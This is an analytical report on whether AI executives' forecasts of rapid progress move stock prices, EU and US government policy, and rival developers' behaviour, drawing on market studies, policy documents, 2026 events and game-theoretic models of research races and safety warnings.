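Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked for the winners and losers that an average can hide. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's usage. They measured each American company's exposure by how strongly its shares had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the fifth of companies with the highest exposure to the fifth with the lowest. Exposure varied even among technology companies. The advertising software firm AppLovin ranked highest in the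 S&P 500, while the chip maker AMD was among the companies whose shares tended to fall when AI use grew.

High-exposure shares beat low-exposure ones by 1.7% over the five trading days surrounding 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

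High-exposure shares also did better, by 0.34%, in weeks without a release from any of the five leading developers. Investors seem to learn about AI gradually as well as on launch days. Some of what they learn between launches could come from forecasts, but it could equally come from sales figures, new uses or customers' own experience.

| Study | Events | What moved | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 releases, almost all closed models | Long-term Treasury yields | Down more than 10 basis points at some maturities |
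| Björkegren | 24 closed releases | 30-year Treasury yields | Down 13 to 18 basis points |
| Björkegren | 23 open releases | 30-year Treasury yields | Up 11 to 15 basis points |
| Borri and colleagues | 29 releases by leading developers | High-exposure shares relative to low-exposure ones | Up 1.7% in five days |

### What is known about predictions themselves

Every event in the table is a release. A release gives investors a product they can test and also changes their expectations about the next one, so prices may move partly because of those expectations. But the expectations come from seeing a model work. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, which records what volunteers think after a launch and has no connection to what Altman or Amodei predicted before it.

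A study of executives' statements would be hard to do well. OpenAI has no share price, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026, so researchers would have to look for the effect of their forecasts in the share prices of companies that supply them, buy from them or own shares in them. The effect may also be small. Suppose that an AI share typically moves 3% a day and that a forecast shifts it by 0.5%. Researchers would then need about 280 forecasts, each made on a day without other AI news, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would also have to find the day the speaker first made each forecast.

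Research on companies' forecasts of their own earnings suggests how investors might respond to AI forecasts. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) found that share prices responded to bad news in any case, but to good news only when managers backed it with statements that investors could later check. The theory of cheap talk predicts roughly this when a speaker gains from optimism. Investors can check an earnings forecast within a year. "AGI in two to three years" takes longer to check and has no agreed definition, so it should move prices less.

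Product preannouncements, which describe products before they are ready, are a closer match. *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha, 2007) found that shareholders gained in the long run only when the company kept reporting on the product's progress. In the short run, returns were higher for specific announcements than for vague ones. If AI investors behave similarly, OpenAI's published figures on how often its agents complete research tasks should influence them more than Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity. But both studies predate the AI boom and concern listed companies whose investors had years of results to compare with the promises.

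Funding documents don't settle whether investors respond to forecasts or to finished models. Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings but few dates, and Amazon's agreement with OpenAI doesn't disclose the milestone that would trigger Amazon's second payment. A venture fund may well have invested because it believed a forecast, but it has no duty to publish its reasons.

### The September call to slow down

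On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress in AI, and Altman and Musk soon backed him. When markets reopened on Monday, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, and the Korean memory chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung lost more than 6% and 4%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), in The News International, reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4% in New York.

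The wider market fell only slightly. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1% fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq, but the loss had narrowed to 0.56% by the close. The S&P 500 lost 0.48%.

Investors had several other worries that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists rising oil prices after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, high inflation, and the prospect of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates that Wednesday, which market prices implied was 88% likely. Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027, which may have hurt SoftBank in particular.

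But expensive oil and higher interest rates can't easily explain which shares fell. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 1.67%, while communication services, the group that contains Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who argued that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had, while chip makers would lose orders. Dan Ives, another analyst, doubted that spending was in danger and thought a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up. Both views could explain Meta's rise, but only Luria's explains Nvidia's fall.

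This is the best evidence from 2026 that executives' words alone can move prices, because no developer released a model or signed a contract that weekend. But investors seem to have reacted much more to what the executives wanted to happen to AI development than to what they thought AI would be able to do. If investors had traded on the same essay's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases, they would have had reason to buy chip makers' shares.

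The week before, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% in a post that spread widely. But the reports of a worldwide sell-off date from the Monday after Amodei's essay. This comparison is only suggestive, because Hubinger is less powerful than Amodei and his post may have prepared investors to take the essay seriously.

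Amodei was also unusually believable, because he was calling for a slowdown two months before his company sold shares to the public. Luria was still sceptical, noting that no company had announced a halt to training and saying that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Some investors presumably agreed, which would help explain why the overall fall was so small.

### The November sell-off

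On Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Two days earlier, the Nasdaq had lost its entire gain for the year. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the two events together in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, but the post did not cause the fall, which came first.

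AI shares had in fact been falling for weeks, as the table shows.

| Trading day | Fall | News beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | S&P 500 0.48%, Nasdaq 0.56% | The call to slow down; dearer oil; an expected rise in interest rates |
| 5 November | Nasdaq 5.5% | Democratic gains in the US elections |
| 20 November | S&P 500 3.7%, Nasdaq 1,261 points | Anthropic's stock market debut the day before |

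The market had peaked on 6 October. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall on 5 November to fears that Democrats would regulate AI more tightly and hold up data centres, which already faced local opposition and doubts about funding. Nvidia lost 9% that day and AMD 17%. The Nasdaq closed almost 12% below its record, more than two weeks before Wang's post. As in September, the threat of restrictions on building AI hurt chip makers most, but this time it came from politicians who could impose them.

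The causes of the fall on 20 November are less clear. *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) attributes it to a sell-off in AI shares, which mostly describes the fall rather than explaining it. The S&P 500 had by then fallen for seven days in a row, its longest losing streak since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Anthropic's shares sank on their second day of trading (Venema, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*, 2026). Some funds may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, though that is a guess.

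The market fell on 20 November even though, that same day, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof prompted Wang's post. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day, a Saturday, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Either investors had not absorbed the news before trading closed, or other worries outweighed it. Prices can therefore fall when a finished result comes out, just as they can when a forecast does, which is why economists average over many releases.

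AI shares recovered on Monday 23 November, the first day investors could trade on Wang's superintelligence announcement. The recovery doesn't show that such announcements raise share prices, because Nvidia also reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that morning after he had resigned.

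## Do governments act on developers' forecasts?

Governments have to explain their spending in public, so their reasons are easier to trace than a venture fund's. Officials publish draft laws and, in the European Union, must answer requests for documents. The best-documented case of a government relying on AI executives' forecasts comes from one such request.

### One sentence in a budget speech

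On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference in Brussels that the EU's next long-term budget had to be more flexible. When officials negotiated the current one, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

In the full *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), these sentences support her complaint that the EU budget was too rigid. The EU had allocated 90% of it in advance, and flexible funds came to less than 4%. Her other example of what budget planners could not foresee was natural disasters.

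The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out where the prediction came from. The Commission eventually supplied statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*.

On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. It had 73 signatories at that point (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and more than 200 within a week. The letter called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The signatories also wanted the Commission to take independent scientific advice, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to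 retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

A spokesperson defended the Commission by saying that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This claim is narrower than von der Leyen's because it has no date. It is also about as much as a listener could infer from the executives' dates under the theory of cheap talk.

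### Did the forecast reach the money?

The disclosure shows that the Commission relied on the three executives as sources for a sentence, but it is harder to establish whether it relied on them for any spending decisions. Several EU documents from 2025 contain similar forecasts alongside different policies, and the forecasts became vaguer as the documents became more binding.

| Date | Document | What it predicts | Policy it supports |
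|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | von der Leyen's speech in Paris | "Some expect" models near human reasoning "within a year's time" | A plan to raise €200 billion for AI |
| April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | A leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" | Up to five AI "gigafactories" |
| May 2025 | von der Leyen's budget speech | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | A more flexible budget |
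| September 2025 | Draft law on gigafactories | AI "close to matching human capabilities" | Legal powers to support gigafactories |
| January 2026 | The adopted law | AI that can do "highly complex and diverse tasks" | The same |

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) has the clearest link between a forecast and public money. The Commission began its case for gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training AI models, with the expectation that the next generation of models would move towards AGI, "matching human capabilities". It said that the best EU supercomputers for AI had up to 25,000 advanced chips and that leading the next wave would take far more. It therefore wanted sites with over 100,000 chips each and aimed to raise €20 billion. It gave no source for the expectation about AGI.

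The Commission had other reasons to build gigafactories, though. It had announced them in January 2025, in a competitiveness strategy published before the action plan and both speeches. The action plan also cites global competition, supply chains and independence from foreign technology, which an official who thought AGI was decades away could have accepted as reasons to build.

The law's drafting history supports this reading. A September draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), no longer mentioned AGI in its justification for the gigafactories, though it still mentioned matching human capabilities. The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), omits that phrase too. The scientists' letter came between the two versions and may have prompted the second cut,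 but the reference to AGI was removed two months before the letter. The programme also grew from five sites to seven. If the policy had depended on the forecast, removing the forecast should have reduced support for the policy. The forecast may still have helped to start the programme, when it was easier to promise the money than to find it.

Raising the money has been slow. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for seven AI gigafactories, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract €20 billion more from companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the computing power a "strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). But only about €1 billion was committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Open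 Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites an official estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site, so seven would cost at least €28 billion to €35 billion.

The budget speech had even less apparent effect. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen described as "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. She had asked for flexibility in May, but her reasons also included the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and floods. It is hard to believe that she would have proposed a rigid budget if Altman's forecast had been 2040.

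### What developers told Washington

American officials have heard many forecasts directly from developers, but there is much less evidence of what they did with them.

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that stop most people from making biological weapons. He asked for a secure chip supply chain and a testing regime for new models. In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. That was roughly in line with the forecast, though Anthropic was judging its own model. Congress had still passed no law requiring tests.

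In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments. Anthropic relied heavily on its forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for national security testing, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027, a deadline that is hard to justify without the forecast. OpenAI, which responded a week later, relied more on the argument that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown America's lead to be narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

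The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. It includes several measures Anthropic had asked for, such as closing loopholes in export controls and evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and Anthropic said publicly that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. But the plan's stated reason for acting is that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, like the space race. That reason would apply whether AGI is two years away or thirty. Officials may have adopted Anthropic's proposals without believing its forecast, or taken the same proposals from someone else's comments.

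#### Chips and the calendar

Export controls are a better test, because the case for them depends on the forecast date. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI, and could then use it to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

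The drawback of export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. If powerful AI is two years away, China cannot finish in time, so the controls work. If it is twenty years away, China probably can, and American companies will have given up years of sales for little benefit. A government that believed Amodei's date would have a strong reason to restrict exports.

The Biden administration imposed the main controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and more than two years before the essay. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Amodei wanted. It reversed the decision in July after Huang lobbied the president, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commission had cited both Huang and Amodei as authorities on human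 reasoning, but they opposed each other in Washington over chip sales, and in 2025 Huang mostly won. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

#### Two administrations, two views of AGI

Some Biden officials held views close to Amodei's. Ben Buchanan, formerly the White House's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he was unsure whether AI would be able to do almost any mental task within about four years, but that he expected something like that.

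It isn't clear how much of this came from the companies. Officials had met the executives several times, but they could also follow public test results, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. Biden's best-known measure on AI safety, an executive order of October 2023, had other influences too. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. The order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used, so the officials who wrote it were planning for future systems.

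Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

GPT-5's release alone was weak evidence for that. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and a Brussels think tank, point out that GPT-5's scores were in line with the existing trend on several widely used tests. They cite research suggesting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The later step looked smaller because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

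Ten months after Krishnan's post, American authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, Hürriyet Daily News reported in June 2026. According to Anthropic and its partners, its Mythos model could search large amounts of code without human help, find unknown security flaws and combine them. The administration, whose advisers had dismissed the forecasts, intervened once a model existed that raised security concerns. It could do so without changing its view of AGI, because a tool for breaking into computers is a security problem whether or not AGI follows.

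### Marketing or warning?

Critics in Europe and in the Trump administration have accused developers of using forecasts to steer policy, though they disagree about which policies the forecasts promote. Kris Shrishak, a signatory of the scientists' letter, told RTÉ that the Commission risked "wasting public funds" by promoting hype. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

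The forecasts were not as exaggerated as they should have been if they were only marketing. Some expected progress too soon, such as Amodei's about code, but outside experts made larger errors in the other direction. Events in 2026 especially weakened the claim that the executives had no evidence. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude, and von der Leyen's sentence about AI approaching human reasoning in 2026 now looks reasonable, at least for mathematics. The signatories' statement that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning was too strong even when they wrote it. Negele and colleagues list gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scores above human level on PhD-level science tests, though they also list failures from that period,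 including a model that could not reliably run a small vending machine business.

Even an accurate forecast can help sell the forecaster's products, and Huang gains from almost any policy that treats computing power as urgent. Seven gigafactories with a minimum of 100,000 chips each would need at least 700,000 chips, and Stan notes that the chips remain American. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, they would cost at least $21 billion, well over half of the roughly $34 billion that the Commission hopes to raise.

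Developers' requests to governments also suggest that forecasts do not always drive their policy advice. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. Two years later, when he expected AGI sooner, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If his forecast had been driving his advice, the nearer date should have made him more cautious. By late 2026 he was calling for government limits again. Anthropic's requests have been steadier. They include testing that would take the company time and money, but also tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

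Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, try to estimate the cost of the hype, but their figures are weak evidence. They cite a Commission project for using generative AI, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. The project is an office assistant for officials, which doesn't depend on AGI, and the cloud payments all predate von der Leyen's speech. Their argument about the action plan is stronger, because the prediction does appear there as a reason for spending.

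The letter was right about procedure, regardless of how well the prediction has held up, because the Commission could have asked researchers who owned no shares in an AI company. Negele and colleagues did something like this. They reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They also found that European governments had little ability to follow frontier AI on their own, and recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI. Critics of hype thought the Commission was taking AGI too seriously, and Negele and colleagues thought it was not preparing enough, but both wanted it to have better evidence than executives' interviews.

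#### Hassabis explains his choice of words

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios afterwards that he used such terms, "which were a little bit provocative", partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare with more urgency. He said his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough.

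Critics could treat this as a confession, since Hassabis chose the words for their effect at an event where Google was promoting its products. But in the same interview he kept to his forecast of AGI around 2030, which was later than Anthropic's. Officials who want information from him should therefore give his dates more weight than his metaphors.

Hassabis also wanted the US government to adopt an executive order it was considering, which would require tests before developers released new models. He thought this was the moment to "strike while the iron is hot". He called Mythos "a good warning shot across the bow" because its abilities had caught businesses and governments unprepared. Although he chose his words to move governments, he was relying on a finished model to make them listen. When OpenAI released Astra that September, the US review was still voluntary.

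### Speed and caution

Forecasts have supported both faster building and tighter safeguards. For speed, the best example is the action plan of April 2025, where the Commission used the approach of AGI as a reason to build gigafactories quickly. Amodei had pushed in that direction two months earlier. After the Paris summit, he said that Europe's plans needed "greater focus and urgency", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*, though he was also asking governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy and share the gains. (In the United States, a congressional commission on China went further in 2024 and recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.)

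Britain's government responded to developers' warnings with caution. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to discuss the risks of AI, including threats to human existence. That October he announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. He acknowledged that some experts thought the worst outcomes would never happen, but said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

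This is as explicit as the Commission's disclosure, and it links the developers' words to a new institution rather than to a line in a speech. Sunak had other motives, since he wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and was about to host a summit on it, but in the speech announcing the action he gave the developers' warnings as a reason for it.

Altman and Amodei were among the sources for both Sunak and von der Leyen. Sunak drew on their warnings and set up a body to check their models, while von der Leyen used their timelines mostly to argue for money and flexibility. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked Washington for both safety tests and 50 gigawatts of power. The White House addressed both safety and infrastructure in its action plan, but it has moved faster on infrastructure. The safety commitments in its September 2026 accord with developers are voluntary.

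## Do rivals speed up when a developer claims fast progress?

Rival developers probably follow each other's claims more closely and more skeptically than governments do, since governments can adopt an AI policy without understanding the technology, while rivals build similar models, compete for the same researchers and lose customers when they fall behind. Economic models of races between firms predict that news of a competitor's progress can make a firm speed up (pursuit) or give up (deterrence), depending mostly on how far behind it is.

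### Who gives up and who catches up

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modelled two firms competing for one patent. Each needs two breakthroughs to win. The harder a firm works, the greater its chance of a breakthrough at any moment, but doubling its effort quadruples its running cost. If both firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard once its rival has made one, while a firm with one breakthrough works harder once its rival catches up.

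The table shows the model's solution for a prize worth 1, a running cost of half the square of effort, and a discount rate of 10% a year. Effort is the expected number of breakthroughs per year.

| The listener has made | Effort if the rival has made none | Effort if the rival has made one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 | Down 29% |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 | Up 48% |

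With these numbers, a firm's effort equals the value it would gain from its next breakthrough. A firm one step ahead has a position worth 0.53, so winning the patent would add only 0.47. If the rival catches up, that position falls to 0.30 and the patent would add 0.70. A firm one step behind has a position worth 0.05, and a breakthrough would bring it level, at 0.30.

Kocourek then let the firms in his model choose whether to announce their progress. Announcing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has none, but it spurs on a rival that has one, and that rival will then keep its own progress secret for good. His numerical results suggest that a firm should announce immediately only if breakthroughs take a long time, and should say nothing if they come quickly, because the rival will soon catch up.

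Four of the leading AI developers announced new or updated models in one week of September 2026, so the leaders look more like firms in a quick race. A claim of fast progress should therefore spur the companies near the front to speed up and discourage mainly those far behind.

An announcement can also show a rival that something is possible. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang in which a research milestone discourages rivals by signaling a wider lead but encourages them by signaling that the project is feasible. In that paper, firms announce milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

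Data on real patent races show some deterrence. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes a study in which winners pushed their research forward while losers did less follow-on work and had to invent around the winner's patent. But a patent is a finished result that gives its owner a legal right to exclude others, and a lead in AI gives no such right.

### Announcing products that do not exist yet

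In Kocourek's model, firms can announce only what they can prove. One of his examples is Samsung's video demonstrating a folding phone. But software companies have often announced products long before they worked, and critics called such products "vaporware". Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in theory that an early announcement can lead buyers to wait for the new product instead of adopting one already on sale. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied whether software makers announced early on purpose to keep competitors from entering a market.

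*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) models a similar strategy with patents, in which a leading firm announces a pending application to influence a follower, first in the product market and later in its research.

These strategies often work through customers, because a competitor stays out of the market if it expects buyers to wait. Altman's forecast that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of could conceivably lead a business to delay a contract with Anthropic. The effect is probably small, because many customers pay for AI as they use it and can switch later, and Google and Anthropic are already in the market. Vaporware seems more likely to deter a start-up that has not yet raised the money to train a large model.

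### When a safety warning is also a boast

Ding's November 2026 paper is the closest theoretical work to the question of AI forecasts, although it covers a different type of statement. In the paper, a developer, A, finds evidence that its model has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish that evidence. Publishing lets others protect themselves, for instance by patching software, but it also suggests to a competitor, B, that A's research is going well.

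In Ding's numerical case, A's tests find a danger 20% of the time. A has reached an advanced stage in 70% of the cases where it finds a danger and in 10% of the others. Only A knows what it found and how advanced it is. Publishing the evidence would prove the danger but would not directly reveal A's progress.

B then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. Accelerating lowers B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing is then riskier. If A is advanced, accelerating also raises B's payoff by 10, since B could still win part of a market that it would otherwise lose. If A is not advanced, accelerating brings no benefit. After a warning, accelerating therefore gives B a net gain of 4 if A is advanced and a net loss of 6 if A is not, so it is worthwhile only if B thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced.

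If A published every danger it found, 70% of warnings would come from an advanced A, and B would always accelerate. But A can stay silent. In the main case, A gains 4 from publishing, but preparing the evidence reduces its payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B accelerates, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not, so an advanced A has more reason to hide what it found.

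If B accelerated after every warning, an advanced A would publish only 8% of its findings and a less advanced A 25%. Only 44% of warnings would then come from an advanced A, and B would lose money by accelerating. If B never accelerated, the share of warnings from an advanced A would return to 70%, and B would do better to accelerate. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 60.6% of warnings, an advanced A publishes 18% of its findings, and a less advanced A publishes 28%. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from an advanced A, so B is indifferent between accelerating and holding back.

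Ding then changes the terms on which A can report. He assumes that each warning cuts accident risk by 3 percentage points and each acceleration adds 4, so warnings raise the overall risk if B accelerates after more than 75% of them.

| Terms for A | Warnings that B answers by accelerating | Findings an advanced A reports | Change in accident risk, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is worth 4 | 60.6% | 18.2% | Down 0.024 points |
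| Publishing is worth 7, because of a higher reward | 100% | 33.3% | Up 0.077 points |
| Publishing is worth 4, and a confidential report is worth 3.75 | 8.3% | 31.3%, publicly or in confidence | Down 0.159 points |

A larger reward, such as a subsidy or legal protection, leads an advanced A to warn more often. B then has more reason to worry about each warning and accelerates after every one. In the numerical case, the harm from the extra acceleration outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings.

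The confidential channel lets A tell defenders without telling B. It reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth slightly less to A, but an advanced A gives up only 0.25 by using it. Acceleration by B harms an advanced A by 3, so if B accelerated after more than 8.3% of public warnings, the expected harm would exceed 0.25. An advanced A would then report everything in confidence, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

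If A gets no outside reward for publishing, publishing is worth only 0.75 to A, and B accelerates after about 11% of warnings. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this case. A would also suffer from an accident, so it publishes only if it expects the protection to outweigh the harm from a faster B. This guarantee no longer holds if A gets publicity or money for publishing, as a company about to sell shares might.

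Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so 60.6% is not an estimate of how OpenAI or Google behaves. The direction of the result also depends on whether B can catch up. Ding notes that news of A's lead would discourage B if the lead were too large to close.

### What changes when nobody can check the claim

In Ding's model, B believes the warning because the evidence is verifiable. A developer can make a forecast without such evidence, and the same numbers show how much difference that makes.

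Before B hears anything, it puts the chance that A is advanced at 22%. If A then claims fast progress without proof, B would benefit from accelerating if its estimate rose to about 39%. This is lower than the 60% needed after a warning, because the claim doesn't confirm any danger. But the claim would raise B's estimate that far only if an advanced A were at least 2.25 times as likely to make it as a less advanced A.

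It is hard to see why a claim of fast progress would be credible evidence that a developer is ahead. A less advanced company can make the same claim just as easily, and an advanced company loses more if its rivals speed up. If investors reward both equally for optimism, the less advanced company has more reason to boast, so rivals should take the boast as a slight sign of weakness. The claim can still be informative if investors reward optimism more when a company has good models, or if the developer has a reputation to protect. Ding's guarantee about safety doesn't apply to forecasts, because a forecast gives defenders no vulnerability to patch.

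But many forecasts, such as "AGI around 2030", are about everyone's progress rather than the speaker's own lead. A rival that believed such a forecast would conclude that the prize is larger or nearer than it had thought, and in Kocourek's model a larger prize makes both firms work harder. This effect could occur whether or not the speaker was ahead, but only if the rival learned something from the forecast that it could not see in its own laboratory.

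### The Mythos warning

Ding built his model around a real event. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI model, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic gave a coalition of companies access so that they could fix their systems first. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, and Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits.

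A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI released to selected users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model adapted for defensive security work. It also enlarged its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which places fewer restrictions on verified users. Willison described the new model as apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos. A week after the release, on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. He compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

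OpenAI had started the access programme in February, two months before the warning, so this sequence does not clearly show it responding to a rival. OpenAI said it expanded the programme in April to prepare for more capable models, and that defences had to grow with them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that the move could be attributed to envy of Anthropic, but described it as a more careful way to release models that could do damage.

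OpenAI then released its next general model, GPT-5.5, in late April and a security version in limited preview on 7 May, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Developers generally need months to train such a model, so OpenAI must have been well into work on GPT-5.5 before it read Anthropic's announcement. The announcement could have changed the release date, but probably not much else.

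Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's schedule. He argues that researchers should not count wider access for defenders as pursuit, because it does not speed up anyone's research. By that standard, nothing OpenAI did on 14 April was clearly pursuit.

Altman's remark is poor evidence too. He may have doubted the warning, as listeners should when a company advertises a product by describing its dangers, but he would have had reason to belittle a competitor's model even if it had alarmed him.

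Mythos would be weak evidence about forecasts in any case, because competitors were reacting to a model that already existed. Anthropic published summaries of the model's test results with its warning, so competitors could judge the model's performance fairly directly.

### A rumour about mathematics

A case from September 2026 is much better documented. OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work began.

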